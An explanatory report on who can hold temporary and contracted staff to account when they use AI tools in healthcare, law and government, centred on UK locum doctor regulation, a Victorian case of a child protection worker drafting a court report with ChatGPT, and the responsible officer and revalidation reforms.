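# Accountability when temporary and contracted staff use AI in consequential roles

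## Who counts as temporary staff, and who can call them to account?

Hospitals, law firms and government departments rely partly on people without permanent posts, such as doctors covering a few shifts, nurses from a staffing agency, freelance lawyers, consultants and officials on short appointments. Some of them now use artificial intelligence (AI) in work that directly affects a person's health, legal rights or money. Accountability means, roughly, that someone can require an explanation from whoever did the work, judge it, and then impose a sanction or have the harm put right. An accountability gap exists when harm occurs and nobody can do any of these things.

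Temporary staff have often left by the time anyone finds an error in work they did with an AI tool. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), by OVIC, the information commissioner that oversees privacy in public bodies in the Australian state of Victoria, describes a case of this kind. A child protection worker used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that counted in the parents' favour. The team manager reviewed the report and signed it off. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a departmental lawyer read it and noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment.

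The department interviewed the worker, who admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. OVIC notes that the worker's resignation limited what the department could do. Nobody could check the denial, because an employer's browsing logs can show that somebody visited the ChatGPT site, but the prompts are stored in the user's own account. OVIC decided on the balance of probabilities that the worker had entered names, partly because colleagues described the worker doing so while demonstrating the tool. An internal review of one year's cases in the same work unit then found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use. The department replaced the report, and the episode did not change the court's decisions about the child.

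OVIC reports nothing to indicate that this worker was temporary. But an ordinary resignation hampered the inquiry, and a temporary worker's departure is usually planned from the start.

### Six kinds of engagement

The everyday labels overlap. "Locum" describes a doctor who fills a post temporarily, for anything from one shift to many months, whatever the contract. *Locum doctor working and quality and safety* (Ferguson, Stringer and colleagues, 2024), an interview study in the English National Health Service (NHS), lists agencies, online platforms, professional networks and word of mouth among the ways locums find work. The same locum can therefore be an agency worker on Monday, supplied by a staffing agency to work under a hospital's direction, and a bank worker on Thursday. A staff bank is a pool of people whom a hospital calls on for extra shifts. Many bank workers already have a permanent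 job in the health service, and others work only through the bank.

An independent contractor is a person or firm that delivers a service while running its own business. A contracted firm differs from a lone freelancer because it sends its own employees, and the client may never learn which of them did what. Short-term appointees are people brought into government by a minister or agency head for a limited period. The host organisation is the hospital, law firm, department or other body where any of these people do the work.

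| Type | Who selects the person | Who directs the work | Who pays the person | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locum | Host, often through an agency or bank | Host's senior clinicians | Host, bank or agency | Host ends the placement |
| Agency worker | Agency proposes, host accepts | Host | Agency, out of the host's fee | Host ends the assignment; agency stops placing the person |
| Bank worker | Hospital or bank operator | Hospital | Hospital or bank operator | Hospital stops offering shifts |
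| Independent contractor | Client | Mostly the contractor, within a brief | Client, on invoice | Client, on the contract's terms |
| Contracted firm's employee | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm; the client can only end or enforce the firm's contract |
| Short-term appointee | Minister or agency head | The appointing office | Public body | Usually whoever made the appointment |

The table shows typical arrangements, but real contracts vary. For a permanent employee, one organisation would fill all four columns. For an agency worker, the host sees the work, while the agency holds the personnel file and pays the wages. Ferguson and colleagues write that NHS hospitals and general practices buy locums' services without taking on an employer's usual responsibilities. Agencies take on some duties, such as checking licences, but the extent varies, and the NHS in England does not oversee how they operate.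 A client who hires a lone contractor has bought a result and may have no right to watch how the contractor produces it.

### How much work is temporary

The NHS in England publishes unusually good figures on temporary staff. NHS England's *NHS Long Term Workforce Plan* shows that spending on bank staff rose from £3.45 billion to £5.2 billion over the three years up to 2021/22. People often misread this figure. Ferguson and colleagues, for example, report it as the rise in spending on temporary staff between 2021 and 2022, but it leaves out agency staff, on whom spending rose from £2.4 billion to £2.96 billion over the same three years. Together, bank and agency spending rose from about £5.85 billion to £8.16 billion. NHS England estimated that temporary staff did the work of about 150,000 full-time people in 2021/22, alongside a permanent workforce of 1.4 million.

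The total has since fallen somewhat. Draft accounts in NHS England's *Financial performance report 2025/26* show bank spending of £6.19 billion and agency spending of £1.18 billion, a total of £7.37 billion, or 7.4% of what NHS providers spent on staff. Bank work now accounts for 84% of temporary staff spending, up from 64% in 2021/22.

Agency spending peaked after the period covered by the workforce plan's figures. *NHS England* (Smyth, 2025), a health minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, gives totals of £3.46 billion in 2022/23, £3.02 billion the next year and £2.07 billion the year after. Spending then almost halved in a single year, the health service's finance chief told its board in *Month 12 financial position 2025/26* (O'Mahony, 2026). NHS England intended this fall. In *Further action to reduce NHS spending on temporary agency staffing*, it told hospital trusts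 to cut agency spending by at least 30% in a year and aimed to end agency use altogether by the close of the government's term. In 2025/26, trusts spent 10.8% less than planned on agency staff but 15.7% more than planned on bank staff, so some of the demand for temporary staff probably shifted from agency to bank.

The bank had overtaken agencies earlier among doctors. The REC, a trade body for recruiters with an interest in the policy, cites NHS statistics showing that spending on doctors and dentists in 2023/24 was £1.9 billion through the bank and £1.13 billion through agencies. Agency spending remains large elsewhere. Ireland's health service spent more than €900 million on agency personnel in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *HSE under pressure over health agency staff* (2026).

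The move from agency to bank staff ought to improve accountability a little, because it removes a middleman and the hospital that sees the work also keeps more of the records. It does not address short stays. Spending on contracted firms is recorded separately in the accounts, and NHS providers spent a further £188 million on consultancy in 2025/26, a quarter more than they had planned.

### Five routes to account

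*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and pass judgment, and sanctions may follow. Describing any such arrangement requires specifying who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. Temporary staff face five main kinds of forum, which differ most in what they can still do after the person has left. The legal details below apply to England, except those for doctors, which apply to the whole UK.

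Professional discipline is the route that works best after a worker has left, because it does not require them to still be in the job where the harm occurred. UK health regulators decide whether to restrict or remove a practitioner's registration by judging whether their fitness to practise is impaired, and patients, employers and colleagues can all complain. For doctors, the General Medical Council investigates and a tribunal decides, with powers to impose conditions, suspend the doctor or strike the doctor off. However, someone must first notice the error and connect it to a name, and Ferguson and colleagues found that hospitals' own oversight arrangements often did not adequately cover locums. Professional discipline also requires a register. Management consultants and most government appointees have none, and Victoria keeps no statutory register of social workers, so the child protection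 worker there probably had no licence that could be taken away.

Employer discipline breaks down far more easily. An employer can discipline staff for breaking workplace rules or performing poorly, but the heaviest penalty is dismissal, which has no force once the person resigns. The employer can still finish its inquiry, mention the result in a reference or alert a regulator, but it can't compel a former employee to attend an interview. With an agency worker, the process may never begin, because the host can often end the assignment with a phone call. This quickly protects the host's own patients or clients, but it leaves no finding for the next host to read.

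An injured person who wants compensation has to bring a civil claim, usually in negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused the loss. A court can award damages against someone who left the organisation long ago, but a claimant normally has only three years to sue for personal injury, counted from the injury or from learning of it. The claimant must also find the individual, who must have insurance or money, so claimants tend to pursue the organisation instead. They may rely on vicarious liability, which makes one party, usually an employer, liable for another's wrong, or on a non-delegable duty, which stays with an organisation even when it hires someone else for the task.

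Contract remedies belong to whoever bought the service. If an agency, firm or freelancer fails to deliver what the contract specified, the host can withhold payment, terminate the contract, claim damages or call on an indemnity (a promise to cover the host's losses). The host normally has six years to sue. It doesn't have to identify the employee who typed the prompt, so this route suits contracted firms well. But many contracts cap the supplier's liability, a small supplier may go out of business, and the patient or citizen who was harmed usually can't enforce the contract because they aren't a party to it.

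Public law applies mainly to institutions. Courts can quash an unlawful decision, and auditors, ombudsmen, privacy regulators and legislative committees can investigate, publish and in some cases issue orders. Staff departures matter less because the institution remains, but a late claim can still fail because a claimant seeking judicial review must file promptly and at most three months after the grounds arose. In Victoria, for example, OVIC found that the department had broken two privacy principles. It ordered the department to forbid and block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff, and to report on its progress until September 2026. The order does not penalise the worker. Criminal law can, and a prosecutor may charge someone years after they left a post, but the closest offences generally require dishonesty or gross negligence, so ordinary careless use of a chatbot would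 seldom qualify.

### Nobody blamed, or the wrong person blamed

All five routes may fail to reach the right person, and two ideas from the academic literature describe how.

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding who is responsible for an outcome when many people contributed to it. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, formulated it for government, where so many officials shape a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He rejected the two usual answers, assigning responsibility by rank and sharing it across the whole group, as distorting the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome and did so voluntarily, and then to examine the excuses that go with each test.

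Helen Nissenbaum identified the same problem in computing in 1996, and she revisits it in a paper with Cooper and colleagues. She found it at four levels. No single person at a software company makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate parts of the software, each program depends on other programs, and hardware may also be at fault. Cooper and colleagues add that developers of machine-learning systems now routinely build on models that other companies trained. When the user is a temporary worker, the parties involved also include an agency, a host and a supervisor who may have known the worker for a day.

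Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the opposite failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator protects a system by taking the blame for it, despite having barely controlled it. One case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for a crucial water level, and the substitute reading was wrong. Operators who thought there was too much water shut off the emergency pumps, and within two weeks a front-page headline blamed "human error". Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that they were blamed while the designers, managers and regulators were not. She works from a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so her evidence shows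 that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

Temporary staff are exposed to both failures. Suppose a consultancy's team drafts a report with a chatbot, the client's manager accepts it, and the team disbands. Everyone had a part in the report, but nobody answers for it. Or suppose a locum works a first shift in a hospital that uses an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The locum did not choose the tool and may not have been trained to use it, but the locum's name is on the note and the hospital can easily end the placement.

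The obvious remedy for the problem of many hands is a certification duty, which makes whoever signs a document answerable for its contents, regardless of who or what drafted it. But this rule can make the signer a crumple zone, blamed for failures outside their control, if they had no real chance to check the draft or refuse the tool. In Victoria, the worker chose to use ChatGPT and could have reread the passage about the doll, so was not blameless. The manager who signed the report also missed the passage. OVIC still held the department responsible for the legal breach. The department had given its staff no rules or training on such tools and had not restricted access to them.

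## Do locum doctors escape professional discipline?

Formally, locum doctors do not escape professional discipline. A locum in the UK holds the same registration as any other doctor, so the regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), keeps its power over them when they change posts. The GMC's *Fitness to practise statistics 2018* describes a single process for concerns about any registered doctor. In *The quality and safety of locum doctors*, a review of earlier research, Ferguson and Walshe (2019) also point out that the same standards and regulations apply to locums.

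The GMC can act only on concerns that reach it. When a permanent doctor makes an error, the people who notice it, investigate it and oversee the doctor usually work for one organisation. A concern about a locum may have to pass through three or four, and much of it gets lost. Yet many locums expect to be blamed when something goes wrong, and GMC data show that they are more likely than other doctors to be sanctioned. This could happen if minor concerns tend to get lost while serious ones reach the GMC with the locum named.

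### How a concern gets lost

A concern usually starts on the ward, where someone should enter it in the hospital's incident-reporting system. The locum may know more about the error than anyone else but be unable to report it. *Temporary staff* (March 2024), a report by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which examines risks to patients in England, found that temporary staff did not always have the log-in these systems require. Sometimes even a temporary nurse in charge of a shift lacked one. A permanent colleague can file the report instead, but may be unable to answer questions about it.

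If the hospital then investigates, it may not involve the temporary worker. HSSIB read 30 investigation reports from 2022 and 2023 on incidents involving temporary staff. In 18 of them the hospital had not involved the temporary worker, and in another four HSSIB could not tell. Permanent staff routinely took part in the same investigations. The sample is small and covers nurses and healthcare assistants as well as doctors. HSSIB also received only 30 of the 55 relevant reports it had identified, so 18 in 30 is not a national rate. Still, hospital safety teams told HSSIB that their investigations into such incidents were "less thorough".

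Only two of the reports gave a reason for the worker's absence, and in both the hospital had been unable to reach the person. Hospitals often don't have an agency worker's phone number and have to go through the agency. They may then receive a brief and sometimes defensive written statement, usually with no chance of an interview. Such a statement would be a poor way to learn whether a doctor had read an AI scribe's draft before signing it.

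Some of the difficulty of involving temporary staff in investigations is probably imaginary. Agencies told HSSIB that they chased their staff for answers and that the staff wanted to take part. One hospital employee whose job was to support temporary workers had never met one who refused. Another hospital had dropped an investigation because the doctor had left, without trying to contact them. The regulations on employment agencies allow an agency to pass on a worker's contact details if the worker consents, though they don't require it. One hospital put all its agency staff on its own roster, including their contact details, and made this a condition of working there.

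The host must also decide whom to tell about a concern. *The use of locum doctors in the NHS* (Allen, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2021 survey in which 89 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and mental health services, said what they did about concerns of three levels of seriousness. The table shows the share that said they always took each step.

| Step the trust always takes | No harm caused | Potential for serious harm | Someone harmed |
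|---|---|---|---|
| Inform the locum | 51% | 74% | 93% |
| Tell the agency | 42% | 70% | 94% |
| Report to the GMC | 9% | 25% | 67% |
| End the contract early | 11% | 27% | 66% |
| Stop using the locum | 17% | 28% | 63% |

A third of trusts do not always contact the GMC even after a patient has come to harm. This may be less serious than it sounds, because patients can come to harm without any doctor being at fault, and the survey did not ask what the same trusts do about permanent doctors. The middle column is more worrying, because it shows that 30% of trusts do not always tell the agency when a locum's work could have caused serious harm but did not. The agency may be the only organisation still dealing with that doctor a month later.

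Allen and colleagues asked general practices the same questions. About three-quarters said they always report a locum to the GMC when someone has been harmed, but 9% said they never tell the agency. Many of those practices may have no agency to tell, because over a third of practices never use one. Only 16% of the practices responded, compared with about half of the trusts.

Low-level concerns matter mainly when they accumulate. If a permanent doctor writes three careless notes in a year, one department has three chances to notice, but if a locum writes one in each of three hospitals, each hospital sees a single slip and may reasonably let it go. An exit report at the end of each placement would help connect the slips, but only 6.5% of trusts told Allen and colleagues that they always complete one. The same share always gives the locum feedback from colleagues. Ferguson and Walshe found repeated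 warnings in the literature that poor record-keeping may have let weak performers move from one organisation to the next.

If the agency hears of the problem, it should go to the agency's responsible officer, the senior doctor who oversees the doctors connected to an organisation. NHS England's *Locum agencies* confirms that agencies that are designated bodies must appoint one. Ferguson and colleagues spoke to four of these officers in the interview study of locum working in the English NHS. One had previously done the same job inside the NHS, where they knew every doctor personally and could call them in for a talk the same day. At the agency, it could take four days to get hold of someone. Hospitals and agencies both said they had trouble gathering and sharing feedback, and a hospital's responsible officer who telephoned concerns through had a "nagging doubt" that they ever arrived. The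 locums often never heard what others had said about them.

Regulators may have little evidence on which to decide whether to act when agency staff are referred to them. The Nursing and Midwifery Council told HSSIB that hospitals often refer agency staff to it without having completed a local investigation. The agency lacks the information to do one itself. The ombudsman who handles NHS complaints described the same problem. The GMC presumably faces it too, though HSSIB reports no such statement from the GMC.

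### What the host knows, and what the locum can reach

Ferguson and colleagues interviewed 130 people between March 2021 and April 2022. Eighty-eight worked in or with the health service, 34 of them as locums, and the other 42 were patients. The researchers grouped the responses into five themes. Locums were unfamiliar with the places and people they worked with. Services that relied on many locums lacked stability and leadership. Locums met discrimination and exclusion, and they practised defensively. The arrangements for overseeing doctors' work often did not cover locums properly.

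The last theme is how little hosts and agencies know before a locum arrives. Hosts usually skip the interview and reference checks that a permanent candidate would face, and rely on partial information from the agency. The agency may know just as little about the job. Agencies told a second investigation, HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety* (September 2024), that hospitals commonly gave them only the date, time, type of worker and ward name. Agencies send CVs, but these often don't reach the ward. Temporary workers also have no shared system for proving particular clinical skills to a new hospital, so permanent staff have to test those skills again or do the task themselves.

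A hospital consultant who was also a responsible officer told Ferguson and colleagues that when a locum arrives and seems unfit for the job, the consultant can either send the locum home and leave a gap in the rota, or accept the locum and hope for the best. Neither choice settles whether the doctor is competent. A locum who is sent home can work elsewhere the next day with nothing on file, and one who stays treats patients despite a doubt that nobody has time to examine. Allen and colleagues heard something similar from a trust that called the official guidance on locums "perfect world stuff".

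How much a competent locum can do depends on induction and computer access. In the survey, 90% of trusts said they always check documents such as a locum's registration, but only 70% said they always provide an induction that includes access to buildings and computer systems. Locums told Ferguson and colleagues that store cupboard layouts and paging codes differed from hospital to hospital. They sometimes could not work safely because their access to computers, policies and parts of the building was restricted.

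Two of HSSIB's anonymised cases show how this can harm patients. Mary, aged 86, had bleeding inside her chest after a fall and needed a CT scan. The locum looking after her could not request one because the hospital had restricted access to the electronic ordering system. This was one of several reasons for the delay, and she died two days after admission without having had the scan. Enzo, aged 88, got up in the night, fell and broke his hip on a ward partly staffed by temporary workers. Someone had turned off the nightlights. The induction for temporary staff did not include the rule that nightlights must stay on, or the policy that required staff to update his risk assessment after the fall.

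Disciplining the locum in Mary's case for failing to order a scan would be hard to justify. It may be fair to ask whether the locum should have pressed a colleague to order it, but the hospital had created the obstacle. An inquiry confined to one doctor's fitness to practise could easily miss the hospital's role, particularly if the hospital had not first investigated it.

### The expectation of blame

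The locums whom Ferguson and colleagues interviewed expected to become scapegoats when something went wrong. To protect themselves, some ordered extra tests and referrals or left risky decisions to permanent staff. One hospital locum said that others had learned not to interfere, because a doctor who takes part in a patient's care can get into trouble. Locums also took posts below their grade to avoid responsibility in a hospital they did not know. Some permanent colleagues saw this behaviour as a lack of confidence or a way of avoiding work.

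Locums' expectation that they will be scapegoated does not prove that they are. Ferguson and colleagues concede that people with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part, and they interviewed during the pandemic, when they could not also observe the wards. But the trust survey supports the locums' expectation, as 85% of trusts said that they at least sometimes end a locum's contract early over a concern that has caused no harm. This penalises the locum without a hearing, and no finding follows that could clear the doctor if the concern was mistaken.

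Exclusion goes beyond the handling of errors. The GMC's *Understanding the experiences of Locum Agency Locums* (2021) reports a survey of 499 doctors who worked through agencies. Just over half described the work positively, mostly because of its flexibility and pay, but they also named being treated differently from permanent staff as a main difficulty. Many struggled to collect the evidence they needed for their appraisals. When colleagues leave a doctor out of meetings and feedback, fewer people can notice a problem early or explain the circumstances later.

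Fear of losing shifts also keeps temporary staff from reporting other people's mistakes. HSSIB found that some would not raise safety concerns because the hospital might stop booking them, and that workers from ethnic minorities faced a further barrier. Hospitals lose useful information as a result, because staff who move between hospitals can compare them. The National Guardian's Office (2024), which supports NHS staff who speak up, accepted HSSIB's recommendation to identify and address these barriers. It published its review in March 2026 (National Guardian's Office, 2026). HSSIB's interim chief executive wrote in the foreword that this fear was among the most concerning findings of the original investigation.

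### Are locums less safe?

A higher rate of complaints and sanctions against locums would need little further explanation if they were much worse doctors. The best test of this so far covers general practice. Grigoroglou, Walshe and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the clinical practice and prescribing safety of locum and permanent doctors*, used the records of almost 3.6 million patients at 407 English practices between 2010 and 2022. For most comparisons, they picked one consultation at random per patient per year so that frequent attenders would not dominate. They adjusted for differences such as the patient's age, illnesses and neighbourhood.

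The results are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a higher figure means the outcome was more common after seeing a locum. Locums were more likely to prescribe antibiotics (1.22), with raw rates of 10.6% of consultations for locums and 9.0% for permanent GPs. They also prescribed strong opioids slightly more often (1.08). They made fewer referrals (0.85) and ordered fewer tests (0.81), and their patients were less likely to return to the practice within a week (0.88). Their patients were a little more likely to visit an emergency department within a week (1.05), but fewer than one consultation in 200 led to such a visit in either group. There was no difference in emergency admissions to hospital.

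Grigoroglou and colleagues also looked for potentially hazardous prescriptions, such as drug combinations that can cause internal bleeding. In their abstract they report no difference on eight of eleven indicators, but in the paper they define and report only ten, of which three differ. Locums did worse on one of the three, as they were more likely to give patients aged 65 or over an anti-inflammatory painkiller without a drug to protect the stomach. They did better on the other two, which concerned blood thinners combined with such painkillers and a type of asthma inhaler that needs a steroid alongside it.

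Some of these differences may reflect how practices use locums. A practice may give them the simpler cases, or require another GP to approve their referrals and tests. Patients with complicated problems may wait for a doctor they know. The extra antibiotics are harder to explain this way. Locums may prescribe more because they are less familiar with local prescribing policy or more willing to give patients what they ask for.

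The figures on tests and referrals also seem to conflict with the interviews, in which locums described ordering more of both to protect themselves. Restrictions by practices could explain the difference, as could the other form of defensive practice, in which the locum decides as little as possible and leaves the rest to someone else. There is no sign in the records that defensive testing by locum GPs is common enough to raise the overall rate.

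A more serious limitation is that the data do not distinguish locums on their first day from those who have worked at the same practice for months, and some long-standing locums may be recorded as permanent GPs. If the danger is mainly in the first few shifts, this study's averages would partly obscure it.

Evidence from hospitals is thinner. Ferguson and Walshe found only eight empirical studies of adequate quality, most of them small, alongside 34 papers of opinion, guidance and commentary. By far the largest study, published by Blumenthal and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2017, covered about 1.8 million hospital admissions of American patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, between 2009 and 2014. Within 30 days, 8.8% of the patients treated by locums had died, compared with 8.7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.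 Locums' patients stayed in hospital longer and cost more to treat.

Deaths were significantly more common under locums in hospitals that seldom used them. Ferguson and Walshe suggest that such hospitals may not know how to support a temporary doctor. That fits the English interviews, though a result from one subgroup deserves less weight than the main finding. Later accounts of the study disagree about the shortest placements. Ferguson and Walshe say it included only locums who provided at least 60 days of care, but Grigoroglou and colleagues report that mortality was higher for patients of locums who had worked fewer than 60 days at the hospital. Grigoroglou and colleagues also cite a smaller American study in which locums' patients had shorter stays and lower costs, with no difference in deaths or readmissions.

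NHS trusts' impressions are similar. In the survey by Allen and colleagues, 82% rated locums about the same as permanent doctors at avoiding prescribing errors. About half thought continuity of care was worse with locums, and 31% thought locums followed local policies less well. Trusts saw the biggest problems in areas that depend on local knowledge. Overall, the evidence gives no good reason to regard locums in general as dangerous, but it provides little information about doctors in their first days at a new hospital.

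### What the regulator's figures can show

According to Ferguson and Walshe, data that the GMC published in 2018 show that locums were more likely than other doctors to attract a complaint, to have the GMC investigate it, and to receive a sanction. The formal process, then, does not treat locums leniently.

There are at least two explanations, and the data do not distinguish between them. One is that struggling doctors move into locum work. A responsible officer at an agency told Ferguson and colleagues that about 80% of the doctors it placed were excellent, while perhaps 20% were there because they had not succeeded in the NHS. That is one person's estimate, but it would be compatible with the prescribing study, since a small group of poor performers could have little effect on an average over millions of consultations. The other explanation, suggested by Allen and colleagues, is that locums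 are isolated, with less access to the colleagues and support that help a permanent doctor correct a problem before it becomes a formal complaint. The GMC (2016) accepted part of this in its annual report on the profession, writing that locums had in the past been "left unsupported and in many cases unsupervised".

The sanction rate doesn't show how many concerns were never referred to the GMC. If hospitals quietly end placements over small problems and refer only the worst cases, the cases that reach the GMC will be unusually serious and a high proportion will end in sanctions, even though many other concerns are never referred.

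Data on locums has long been poor. In 2002 an MP asked how many agency locums had been found working in NHS hospitals after the regulator had suspended them or removed them from the register, and the minister replied that the government did not collect the figure centrally (Hansard, 2002). The GMC later improved on this, counting 43,346 doctors who did some locum work in 2017, or 18.3% of the total. Its *Number of doctors choosing to undertake locum work rises* put the increase since 2013 at almost 12,000. The figures left out Northern Ireland and GPs in Wales. The 2017 count was still the most recent that HSSIB could cite when it wrote about temporary staff in September 2024.

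### The case of Daniel Ubani

In the best-known British failure, the regulator did eventually act against the doctor. In February 2008 Daniel Ubani, who practised in Germany, flew to England to work a weekend for Take Care Now, a private firm that covered nights and weekends for GPs in Cambridgeshire. It was his first shift in the country. He visited David Gray, a 70-year-old man in pain from kidney stones, and injected 100 milligrams of diamorphine, ten times the recommended maximum. Gray died within hours. Ubani later said that he had been exhausted and confused the drug with pethidine, the painkiller he knew from Germany.

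Ubani could have been stopped earlier. European rules at the time prevented the GMC from testing the English of doctors who had qualified elsewhere in the European Union, but local health authorities kept their own lists of approved GPs, and Leeds had turned him down because of his English. He then applied in Cornwall, which accepted him, and a place on one list allowed a doctor to work anywhere in England. Leeds had recorded its doubt about his English, but that record did not reach Cornwall or Cambridgeshire.

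In 2009 a German court convicted Ubani of causing death by negligence and gave him a suspended prison sentence and a €5,000 fine. The conviction blocked his extradition to Britain, which angered Gray's family. An English coroner ruled in February 2010 that Gray had been unlawfully killed. That June, more than two years after the death, a GMC panel struck Ubani off, ending his right to practise in the UK. He went on working as a doctor in Germany.

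Ubani faced some discipline, and he was at fault, because the dose was a gross error. But the firm had sent him out alone with a drug he did not normally use, and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health providers in England, criticised the firm for failing to act on earlier overdoses of the same drug. The case also affected other locums. More than a decade later, a GP locum, apparently with Ubani in mind, told Ferguson and colleagues that one doctor from Germany whose patient had died had added "a whole layer of extra negativity" to the way people saw locums in general.

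### A shared database: the American comparison

In the United States each state licenses its own doctors, so a locum who works in five states normally needs five licences, and each state's board can revoke only its own. To address the risk that a doctor in trouble would simply move to another state, Congress created the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that opened in 1990. State boards report disciplinary action to it, and insurers report malpractice payments. Hospitals must report restrictions lasting more than 30 days on a doctor's right to treat patients there. They must also search the database before granting that right, even temporarily.

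An American hospital must report a doctor who gives up the right to practise there while under investigation, so resigning does not keep the matter off the record. English hospitals can check the GMC's register and the alert notices that the NHS circulates about professionals who may pose a risk, and 90% of trusts say they always make these checks before a locum starts. But if an American hospital stops booking a locum without opening a formal review, it generally has nothing to report, and an English hospital that does the same leaves nothing on the register.

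## Which reforms brought locum doctors within reach, and did they work?

The main British reform assigns each doctor to a single named senior doctor, the responsible officer, who must gather evidence about the doctor's work wherever it takes place. The reform has largely settled who is in charge of each locum, but it has done badly at getting information to that officer. Hospitals now nearly always check a locum's papers on arrival, though few routinely report how the locum performed.

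### One doctor, one responsible officer

Parliament created the role of responsible officer in 2008. An official note on the 2008 Act, *New section 45A of the Medical Act 1983*, states that the aim was to link all doctors, employed or self-employed, to a responsible officer. It lists larger locum agencies among the organisations that should appoint one. Ministers set out the details in *The Medical Profession (Responsible Officers) Regulations 2010*, which took effect in England, Wales and Scotland in January 2011.

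A designated body is an organisation that must have a responsible officer. All NHS hospital trusts are designated bodies. A locum agency in England or Wales qualifies if the government owns it or if it supplies doctors under a national framework agreement, which sets the terms on which public bodies hire from approved suppliers. The Department of Health's *The Role of the Responsible Officer* (2010) points out that officials already audited the framework agencies' arrangements for keeping care safe.

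The 2010 regulations already covered these locum agencies, although NHS England credits a 2013 amendment with bringing them in. Those regulations made an agency's designation depend on one purchasing contract, which was due to end in June 2011. *The Medical Profession (Responsible Officers) (Amendment) Regulations 2013* replaced the reference to that contract with one to its successor.

A doctor can have only one responsible officer at a time. To find the right one, the doctor works down a list and stops at the first description that fits:

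1. A doctor in training connects to the body that runs the training.
2. A GP in England connects to NHS England, which keeps the list of GPs allowed to treat NHS patients. This covers GP locums too.
3. A doctor whom a designated body employs connects to that employer.
4. A doctor who contracts with a designated locum agency connects to the agency.
5. A doctor who works only through some other agency connects to NHS England's local team.

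A permanent hospital doctor who takes agency shifts at weekends remains the hospital's responsibility. A doctor signed up with several designated agencies is the responsibility of the one through which they did most clinical work in the previous calendar year. So a locum who moves most of their work to a second agency in January can remain the first agency's responsibility until the next year.

The responsible officer must ensure the doctor has regular appraisals, set up procedures for investigating concerns, refer the doctor to the GMC where appropriate, and keep records. In England the officer must also check the doctor's identity and references. An officer at an agency has all these duties towards doctors who work in hospitals the agency doesn't run. The regulations also make the locum pay for this oversight. The agency calculates the cost and sends the doctor a written demand, whereas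 a hospital has to fund the oversight of its own employees.

The appraisal must take account of "all available information" about the doctor's work for any organisation, but neither the 2010 regulations nor the 2013 amendment expressly obliges a host organisation to send information to a responsible officer elsewhere. *The development and impact of medical revalidation*, the final report of a research project, identifies a related weakness. Responsible officers answer to the GMC as doctors, but the regulations do not make the designated body accountable for revalidation or give anyone the power to decide whether an organisation is fit to be a designated body.

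### Yearly evidence and three possible recommendations

Revalidation, the renewal of a doctor's licence, began in 2012. It normally happens every five years and is based on annual appraisals. According to the Department of Health, the evidence for an appraisal includes feedback from several sources, a record of continuing education, verified information on clinical performance, and the outcomes of investigations into complaints and safety incidents. In *Supporting organisations engaging with locums and doctors in short-term placements*, a guide for NHS England, Chapman and Cohen (2018) add that a locum's appraisal must cover every role held that year but need not list every placement.

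NHS England's *Advice and guidance for locums and doctors in short-term placements* says that locums revalidate "in exactly the same way as any other doctor", but acknowledges that they can have trouble finding a responsible officer or collecting evidence. The Department of Health wanted each revalidation recommendation to be a positive assurance of fitness, which requires more than an absence of concerns. If a locum spent a week in each of several hospitals, those hospitals may be able to report only that they had no concerns.

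Walshe, Boyd and colleagues, in *Implementing medical revalidation in the United Kingdom*, set out the three recommendations open to the officer:

- **Revalidate.** The GMC renews the licence.
- **Defer.** The evidence is incomplete, or a local process such as an investigation is still running.
- **Report non-engagement.** The doctor has not taken part, and the GMC may withdraw the licence.

The officer cannot use a doctor's poor performance as a reason to recommend withholding revalidation. Someone has to raise it separately, through a local investigation or a referral to the GMC, and the officer must know about it for that to happen.

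In 2015 Walshe and colleagues surveyed responsible officers across the UK, and 374 of them (63%) replied. About a third said that more doctors causing concern had come to light since revalidation began, and 26% had seen more referrals to the GMC. Only 3% reported a fall in either. These are officers' impressions of a system they ran, but they suggest that revalidation had some effect on doctors in general. The survey is weaker evidence about locums, because fewer than half of the officers at locum agencies replied.

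The recommendation itself was imprecise. Twenty-eight per cent of officers had recommended revalidating a doctor about whom they still had concerns, and 78% had deferred at least one doctor because the evidence was incomplete. *The use of locum doctors in the NHS* (Stringer, Ferguson and colleagues, 2023) cites a national survey of responsible officers which found that they deferred locums more often than other doctors. Some of those locums may have been disorganised or evasive. Others probably asked for feedback that hospitals never supplied, in which case the missing feedback counted as a gap in the doctor's own evidence.

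### Four hospitals and one agency

Suppose a doctor works at four hospitals in one year, always through the same framework agency. She has finished her training, is not a GP, and has no employment contract with any hospital. Her designated body is the agency, and would be even if she had spent ten months of that year at one hospital.

While the locum is at the third hospital, a pharmacist finds that a discharge letter the locum signed lists a drug the patient is allergic to. An AI scribe had drafted the letter. The patient has already taken the drug and fallen ill. The table sets out who should tell whom.

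| Who tells | Whom | What | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third hospital | The doctor | The incident, the records and the outcome | NHS England guidance |
| Third hospital | Agency's responsible officer | The incident, at once if the concern is significant | NHS England guidance |
| The doctor | The agency | The same incident | NHS England guidance |
| Agency's responsible officer | GMC | A concern about fitness to practise, where appropriate | 2010 regulations |
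| Agency's responsible officer | Fourth hospital, if she is working there | Any significant concern or restriction | NHS England guidance |
| The doctor | Fourth hospital, before she starts | Any restriction on her practice | GMC professional standards |

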